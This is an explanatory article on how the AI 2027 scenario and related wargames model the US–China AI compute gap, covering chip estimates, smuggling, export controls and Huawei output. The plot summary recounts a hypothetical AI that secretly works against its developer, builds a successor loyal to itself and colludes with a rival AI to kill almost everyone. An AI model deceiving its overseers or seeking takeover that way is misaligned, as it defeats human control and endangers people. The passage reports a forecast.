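# The US–China compute gap in AGI scenario forecasts and wargames

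## What the compute gap is and how scenarios and wargames use it

The US–China compute gap is the difference between the processing capacity of American and Chinese AI chips. Developers use this capacity, known as compute, to train and run AI models and carry out research experiments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Forecasters who write detailed scenarios of its arrival, and designers of the wargames played alongside those scenarios, mostly assume that the United States has far more compute than China.

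The assumption matters most to whether the company with the most advanced AI can stop without being overtaken. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, centers on that choice. In the scenario, an American company leads the world, its safety staff suspect that its AI is working against them, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The two-month figure depends heavily on how many chips each country has and how many of those a single project can use. It also depends on what China gains by stealing an American model.

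### Counting chips

AI chips differ too much in processing power for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, between mid-2025 and mid-2026 China smuggles in 60,000 Nvidia GB300s, makes 2 million Huawei 910Cs and legally imports about 1 million weaker chips. The smuggled chips are only 2% of the total by number but 30% by processing power (450,000 of 1.5 million H100e), because each GB300 counts as 7.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.4.

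Those 1.5 million H100e are a flow, the chips a country adds over a period. The stock is the total it has at a given date, and in the same passage China's stock doubles from 1.5 million to 3 million. Export bans cut the flow but don't remove chips already in the stock. But when a stock doubles in a year, half of it is less than a year old, so an effective ban would show up in the total fairly soon.

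H100e figures measure only rated processing power. A large fleet of weaker chips from several makers is harder to connect and program than a smaller fleet of identical strong ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their scenario the Chinese project solves most of the problem within about a month, with help from the model it has just stolen.

"The gap" can also refer to either national totals or single projects, and a statement about it is of little use unless it's clear which are being compared. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, American companies together have seven times China's compute in August 2027, but OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, has only twice as much as DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart, because DeepCent uses almost all of China's chips.

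### What developers do with the chips

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so a developer with half the chips must train for twice as long or settle for a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenBrain's new data centers can perform 10²⁸ in 150 days, 500 times as many.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. They fit in a file of a few terabytes. A thief who takes the file can run the model without paying to train it, but still needs chips to run copies and develop the model further. In *AI 2027*, months after DeepCent obtains OpenBrain's weights, its research moves at half OpenBrain's pace. *AI 2027* attributes this mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute.

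Running AI models and running experiments require the same chips. By June 2027 OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of an AI that writes and tests research code, and 25% on experiments, which are mostly small trial runs to find out which new methods work. Experiments get the larger share because they limit research more than a shortage of labor does. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, describes the sceptics' argument that if every new idea needs compute to test, a million tireless AI researchers may not speed things up much. He thinks the argument is right in direction but too strong. Either way, chips become more important to the race because they limit how fast even automated research can go.

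### Export controls and rented chips

Export controls are the American and allied rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded them since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the stronger H200. The conditions included case-by-case review, testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, a ban on military use and a cap at half the number sold to American customers (TechBriefly, *Nvidia mandates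 full upfront payments for H200 orders in China*, 2026). Few H200s were shipped for months, partly because Chinese customs officials blocked the first shipments. Nvidia had sold none to China by late February (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026), and in July a US official was still calling the exports "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August Beijing let in a limited number under its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026, carried by Ya Libnan).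 On November 19 BIS extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy top Nvidia chips had been able to get around the rules by renting them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Rented chips train a model as well as owned ones do, but they do not appear in counts of chips inside China. The owner, or a government with power over the owner, can also end the renter's access.

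The November rule gives Washington some of that power. It covers advanced chips anywhere in the world that will go into a data center, or a linked group of them, supplying Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores roughly 15,800 on this BIS measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far below the millions in the scenarios. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for such chips, and data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get one. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the Commerce Secretary thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass chips on. The 90 days run until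 mid-February 2027, and it is not yet clear how much rented compute China will lose.

### Scenario forecasts and tabletop exercises

A scenario forecast is a dated story about the future that gives specifics, such as who has how many chips in which month, what they build with them, and what their rivals do next. Most forecasts estimate the probability of a single event, whereas a scenario combines many guesses that have to be consistent with one another. Readers can later check each guess. The whole story is very unlikely to come true, because so many guesses would have to be right, but vivid detail can make it seem more probable than it is.

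*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, from the present to an ending, with each period describing what would follow from the last. This process was repeated from scratch several times. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extrapolates trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The forecast for 2027, when AI starts to speed up AI research, rests on much less evidence, as the paper acknowledges.

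The AI Futures Project also ran tabletop exercises, or wargames, in which players act as governments, companies or AIs while a crisis unfolds. Each session takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. The team drew on about 25 of these sessions in writing the scenario, according to its main page, although AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives the number as "more than a dozen". The games were useful mainly because players had to choose specific actions. After a theft, someone playing the President must choose between sabotage, a treaty and doing nothing, whereas a writer can simply say that the White House "responds". The team credits the exercises with making them far more concrete than people usually are when discussing AGI.

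The games are weak evidence about chips, however, because players start in a world that the team has already set up. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just automated coding and China is already running a stolen copy of its AI. The authors chose that date as the last point at which their story feels anything like a robust prediction. Players' choices may teach us something about how officials would behave under pressure, but more games would not make the hardware assumptions any more likely to be true.

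### The plot of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario on April 3, 2025.

OpenBrain uses each AI it builds to speed up work on the next. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, so Beijing begins to merge China's AI companies and sends most new chips to a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. OpenBrain automates coding in March and by September has Agent-4, which beats any human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In October, with DeepCent two months behind, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

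In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which secretly builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. That successor makes a deal with China's AI that harms humanity, and in 2030 the system they build together kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and then shuts it down. OpenBrain loses its lead while it builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. The President then has OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their chips. This gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute, and it pulls ahead again. Its superintelligence obeys the committee and makes a deal with China's weaker, misaligned one. Humanity survives, and a handful of people hold enormous power.

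### How much the authors claim for it

*AI 2027* is a forecast with wide error bars. Its authors thought AI progress during 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the story. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the story, an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding arrives in March 2027, while Lifland's median for it was 2030.

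The authors recommend neither ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then wrote the slowdown ending to show the most likely way humans might keep control from the same starting point. They think the committee is right to slow down, but they do not endorse much of what follows in that branch and describe their own policy proposals as quite different.

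### From chip count to decision

The chip gap enters the committee's deliberations through several steps. The scenario starts with the amount of compute in each country, then adds the chips China can make, buy and smuggle in the following years. Because China's chips are spread across hundreds of companies, the national total does little for DeepCent unless they are pooled, so the scenario also has to assume pooling. The pooled total largely determines how many months behind DeepCent is. Once AIs do the research, compute also limits how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can try. This determines research speed, and therefore whether the lead grows or shrinks.

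Theft changes this calculation by giving China a model that its own chips did not produce. AI Futures Project's *Summary* says that the theft shortens the American lead, and that the short lead pushes the United States to continue despite the warning signs. The committee's two-month figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If China has twice as many chips as assumed, or can pool only a fraction of them, the committee faces a different choice.

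## Estimates of China's share of the world's AI chips

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because analysts count different chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, filled data centers in Southeast Asia with Nvidia servers that Alibaba and other Chinese firms then rented, as Grunewald explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Analysts could count a chip in one of its Malaysian data centers as Singapore's based on who owns it, Malaysia's based on where it is, or China's based on who uses it.

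There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts have to estimate the totals. Epoch AI, a research group whose data several of the other estimates use, uses chipmakers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips of each model they sold, then converts these to H100e. It assigns the chips to owners using company accounts and analysts' reports. The world total is fairly well known, but it is harder to decide how many of the chips to count as Chinese. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total above 15 million H100e, and fuller data now put sales from 2022 through the end of 2025 at about 20 million.

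### The shares behind *AI 2027*

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), the scenario's compute supplement, counts a chip as AI-relevant if it has a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. TPP, which BIS also uses, is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19.4, so a chip qualifies if it is roughly a quarter as good as an H100 or better. The cutoff is just below Nvidia's A100, the best chip of 2021.

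Dean estimates that China was using 14% of the world's compute in late 2024, or about 1.2 million of 8.5 million H100e. China's four largest technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned 9%. Owners outside the United States and China had another 9%, and Dean assigns half of that to China because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rented it or smuggled the chips into China. That half is a guess, since he has no count of how much of this compute China used, and it makes up about a third of his estimate.

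He expects the share to stay at 12 to 13% through 2027, as Chinese production and smuggling roughly keep pace with the growth of the world total. In the story, the share is 10% in August 2027.

In a later blog post, the AI Futures Project gave a simpler split for 2024 of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, and expected it to hold through 2027. It cited a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. But the dataset sorts machines by location, and according to the paper many are available remotely, so the match with Dean's estimate of each country's share of use is partly coincidental.

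A second check in the same post uses spending. American companies were reportedly spending about four times as much as Chinese companies on AI chips in 2025, and the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that sanctions made compute 60% more expensive for Chinese buyers. Together, these figures imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). If they got 75% of new chips, China got about 12%.

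### Chips bought openly or made in China

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share had been falling. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that, and Google alone owned about 25%.

Epoch's total for China combines Nvidia's reported revenue from the chips it designed for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20), its earlier A100 sales there, a small number of AMD chips and all of Huawei's Ascend chips. The total excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The data cover only five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one.

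*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, itemizes China's supply, using Epoch's data for the large suppliers. Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD come to about 460,000 H100e, nearly half of it from 1.5 million H20s. Huawei adds about 700,000, bringing the total to 1.16 million, a little under 6% of the world total of 20 million. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms have also made more than a million AI chips, but most are weak, and together they add 200,000 H100e. This brings the chips China has openly bought or made to about 1.36 million H100e, or 7%.

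### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of the compute then in China.

Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and find a buyer, so the report estimates the total at both points. On the supply side, it lists the cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Discounting for false or exaggerated allegations and scaling up for undetected cases gives about 530,000. On the buying side, it multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, following an earlier estimate of smuggling in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. This gives about 700,000. The ranges around these estimates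 overlap heavily, which is mildly reassuring, but both are very wide. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and Epoch drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central guess of 25%.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the listed total. In one, an indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed and accounts for about 111,000 H100e. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed and could not find some 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had bought. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, those chips should be counted with the rented ones. Epoch allows for this by letting the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero in its simulations.

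ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e with a similar simulation. After news of the Supermicro indictment, it raised its median for 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. The two estimates are closer in number of chips (378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch) than in H100e, because Epoch thinks that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

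Customs records suggest that the total has grown since. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. For 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that the suspicious server trade through Southeast Asia is worth at least $11 billion. At the same prices, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch's median for all earlier years. However, the customs category includes ordinary servers, so they infer which servers contain AI chips from the price, $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and not all of this trade went directly to China.

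SemiAnalysis, the research firm where these three work, has a still larger estimate. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) say in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for that market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to up to 1.5 million chips, which is about right if they are all H100s drawing a kilowatt each. By Dean's power figures for the newer B200, 1.5 gigawatts would run only about 900,000 chips, but those would have the processing power of 2.2 million H100s. Either number is far above Epoch's median. The additional year explains part of the difference, but it's hard to tell how much because SemiAnalysis's underlying data are available only to its subscribers.

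### Rented chips

The total for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100e outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this is in Southeast Asia, and the largest unknown is ByteDance and Oracle's cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's analyst built the estimate from known projects and tender documents, then applied a multiplier to account for anything he had missed. He also asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would tell him.

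*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses chip supply to estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent from American clouds, and gets a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. To get the upper bound, the paper starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity set aside for American AI labs leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies could be using all of it only if nobody else rented any, so the upper bound is very weak evidence of their actual use.

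ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems too strong, since most of the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and the engineers' distance from the chips matters little. A more serious limit is that the rented chips are spread over many sites and owners.

### Processing power, electricity and memory

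Epoch calculates H100e from a chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers and says the conversion is most accurate for training. China's share is quite different when the same chips are measured in other units.

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share at 11%. It uses the same Epoch ownership data that yield 5% by processing power, but measures in gigawatts. Its *Compute Forecast* explains that this overstates China's computing capacity because Chinese hardware is less power-efficient. Shares of 11.5% by electricity and 5% by processing power imply that China's chips draw about two and a half times as much power as the rest of the world's for the same work. Gigawatts are therefore a poor unit for comparing AI developers in a race, though they are reasonable for planning power grids.

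Accounting for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, also raises China's share. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e because it has very little processing power, but it has plenty of bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. Counting each of China's 1.5 million H20s as one H100 would raise China's total of openly bought and domestic chips from 1.36 million to about 2.6 million H100e, and its share from 7% to about 12%. The rest of the world's total would change less because, by Dean's figures, a B200 has 2.5 times the processing power of an H100 and 2.2 times the bandwidth.

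That advantage is probably shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index that combines processing power with memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its processing power grew 2.6-fold. This means the newest chips, of which China has few, are much better than older ones at running agents.

The choice of measure matters for the scenario because its AI companies use chips both to train models and to run them. Dean switches to bandwidth when he estimates how many AI researchers OpenBrain can run. If China had many H20s, it might be able to run more copies of a stolen model than its H100e total suggests, but it would still be short of compute for training the next one.

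Dean's cutoff is a TPP of 4,000, but an H20, at 0.15 H100e, has a TPP of only about 2,400. Read literally, his definition excludes every H20 and most of the chips from China's smaller makers, about 380,000 of the 1.36 million H100e. It isn't clear whether he meant to leave them out, because his estimates for China come from ownership shares rather than a list of models.

The rating of Huawei's chips matters even more. *AI 2027* counts each Ascend 910C as 0.4 H100e, while ChinaTalk's totals, which use Epoch's data, imply 0.77. The 2 million 910Cs that China makes by mid-2026 in the scenario would be worth 0.8 million H100e at the first rating and 1.5 million at the second. Both ratings are for chips that work as advertised, but ChinaTalk says it's an open question how well Huawei's hardware and software perform in practice, so the lower rating may be closer to what users get.

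China's government also publishes totals, but they aren't directly comparable with the independent counts. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the official total is about 1.6 million H100e if officials used 16-bit speeds and 0.8 million if they used 8-bit speeds. The total may include chips too weak for Dean's definition, and it presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Officials also have no obvious reason to include smuggled chips. The 1.6 million figure therefore can't confirm the independent counts, even though it is close to them.

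### Adding up the chips

The sum below uses ChinaTalk's estimates for openly bought, domestic and rented chips, and Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips. All figures are in millions of H100e and are for about the end of 2025.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought openly or made in China | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| **Total inside China** | **1.25** | **2.02** | **3.27** |
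| Rented abroad | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| **Total in use** | **1.85** | **3.05** | **5.07** |
| Share of 20 million, inside China | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Share of 20 million, in use | 9% | 15% | 25% |
| Share of 15 million, in use | 12% | 20% | 34% |

The 20 million denominator is the better match because it covers sales to the same date. The world total already includes the smuggled and rented chips, so counting them as Chinese lowers another country's count. The extremes are unlikely because they require all three parts to be at the same end of their ranges. ChinaTalk gives a narrower range for its total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, with a median of 2.8 million. A companion article that worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models also came to about 2.8 million. Some of Megaspeed's chips may appear twice in the table, as smuggled and as rented.

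Two more recent findings fit the middle column. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 analysis of customs and production data, in which 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% is Epoch's newest estimate of China's share and twice its ownership figure. The change in method probably explains most of the difference, since Chinese customs record some of the servers that exporters never declare. In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's compute, compared with 55% in the table.

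### How *AI 2027*'s numbers compare

The scenario gives China 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 and 3 million in mid-2026. Growth at a constant rate between those dates would put it at 2.1 million at the end of 2025, close to the table's 2.02 million inside China. Dean's forecast of 18 million for the world at that date was also close. This is very good for a guess made in April 2025 about a quantity that governments don't publish and smugglers conceal, though the width of the ranges means that some of the accuracy is luck.

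The mid-2026 figure is harder to check. If the world's stock grew at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch found for processing power, it was about 32 million H100e by then, and 10% of that is 3.2 million. Licensed imports contributed little. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under the sales approved the previous December. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so that stockpile equals 30% of the AI processing power inside China at the end of 2025.

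The scenario's estimate of China's share looks too low when rented chips are included. Dean's 12 to 13% is the share of the world's AI chips that China uses, and the comparable figure in the table is 15%, with a plausible range that reaches well above 20%. The difference is large enough to affect the race. Epoch's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China make the American total about seven times China's, the same ratio that *AI 2027* has in August 2027. Counting the chips China rents lowers the ratio to just under five if all of them are in third countries, and further if some are in the United States.

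But a third of that larger total is rented, and the November rule could cut Chinese developers off from some of that rented share. The 2 million H100e inside China would keep running.

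## Where China's future chips come from in the forecasts

China can add AI chips by importing them legally, smuggling them or making its own. In *AI 2027*, it does all three and adds 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in the year to mid-2026.

Grunewald made a similar forecast for calendar 2026, after Washington approved sales of the H200. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, his median is roughly 800,000 H100e. He thought legal H200s would make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's chips about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories made for front companies. He left out rented chips.

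The table compares both forecasts with rough estimates of what China got, in thousands of H100e.

| | *AI 2027*, year to mid-2026 | Estimate, same year | Grunewald, 2026 | Estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 250 | few | 480 | 40 (to November) |
| Huawei chips | 800 | 700 | 200 | 880 |
| Smuggled chips | 450 | 470 | 120 | 620 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **about 1,200** | **800** | **about 1,500** |

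The Huawei estimates come from Epoch AI, which puts the company's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. For smuggling, the table uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. For 2026 it uses 620,000 H100e, a very rough estimate of what that year's suspicious server trade would buy. The estimates for the year to mid-2026 add half of the 2025 figure to half of the 2026 figure. The table omits China's smaller chipmakers, which would add about 220,000 H100e in 2026 if Huawei makes 80% of the country's AI compute, as Epoch assumes.

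*AI 2027*'s forecast was fairly accurate, partly because its errors offset each other. Huawei made little more than half of the 2 million chips in the scenario, but the scenario rated each 910C at 0.4 H100e, while Epoch rates it at 0.76. The scenario probably rated the smuggled GB300s too high, at 7.5 H100e each. By Epoch's figure for the B300, a GB300 module with two of those chips is worth 5 H100e. Grunewald's total was too low, even though far fewer legal chips arrived than he expected.

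### Legal imports and Beijing's limits

Washington licensed ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to Reuters. James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, so the licences may have covered as many as 1 million. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other companies later got similar numbers. Grunewald counted about 40,000 in mainland China, or about 4% of that maximum.

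The main obstacle by then was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It makes them keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland. They can still train models on those chips in Malaysia, for example, but the BIS rule of November 2026 applies to chips held abroad.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the figure of 600,000 H200s in storage to two people familiar with the matter. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported, which would come to $4,000 per chip, about a tenth of the H100's launch price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stockpile as Chinese sales, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia has since left Chinese data-center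 revenue out of its quarterly forecast.

If the stockpile is as large as reported, letting it into China would add compute equal to two-thirds of Huawei's total 2026 output. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that a larger sale, of 3 million H200s in 2026, would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders are so worried about AGI by mid-2026 that they merge the country's AI companies and discuss invading Taiwan to get its chips. During the same months, the real Chinese government was turning good chips away, presumably because it doesn't expect 2027 to decide the race. If it changes its mind, there are chips just across the border from Shenzhen.

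### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. Huawei got much of both from abroad. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, shipped more than 2 million dies to companies fronting for Huawei. That would be enough for about 1 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two dies each. TSMC maintains that it followed the rules. Chinese firms also stockpiled some 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

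As the stocks run out, Huawei must get its dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and builds up fine patterns in several passes, which is slower, costs more and creates more chances for defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch doesn't expect SMIC to get past 5-nanometer-class chips before the end of the decade.

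Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Larger dies have lower yields. If defects fall evenly across a wafer (the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into dies), the chance that a die has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. In Epoch's example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70%, and an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%. At that density, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² dies and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. At about 0.5 H100e, the 950 has less processing power than the 910C.

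Even so, SMIC probably has wafers to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month in 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. Making 1.5 million chips would therefore take about 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's 2026 capacity. SMIC has other customers, and some dies are lost in packaging, but this still leaves a lot of spare capacity.

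The tighter limit is memory. HBM consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much still depends on other sources:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
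| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

By these figures, chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of Huawei's compute for the year. The amount of smuggled HBM is very uncertain because Epoch infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The 950PR probably explains much of why Grunewald's forecast for Huawei was too low. He expected an HBM shortage to limit production, but Huawei is using a different kind of memory in half its chips. The 950PR reads its memory at half the speed of the 910C, so Huawei designed it mainly for processing prompts, and it is much less suited to writing answers. Huawei's 880,000 H100e are therefore less useful than the same amount of compute in H100s.

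### Huawei's output through 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, add to the American advantage. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch, more than twice what Huawei makes in the whole year.

Huawei has shelved foreign sales of its AI chips because demand in China already exceeds what it can make, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

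Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This already assumes that CXMT expands its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips pair 2.7 times as much processing power with each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much processing power in total. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but gets 9 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so it still produces about 100 times as much.

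The 1% figure is a baseline for what China could sustain by itself. Huawei will probably do better, because it can smuggle HBM or keep using slower memory. But Epoch estimates that Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it had ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM, which Epoch considers implausible. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of processing power, the baseline for 2028 is 3.2%.

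This is a problem for *AI 2027*, because Huawei's foreign HBM runs out just before the scenario's decisive year. To keep production from falling in 2027, Huawei must find new memory for the equivalent of several hundred thousand 910Cs. Meanwhile, the total compute of chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dean's forecast that China's share would hold at 12 to 13% through 2027 now seems to require either much more smuggling or a large increase in legal imports.

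### The CloudMatrix dispute

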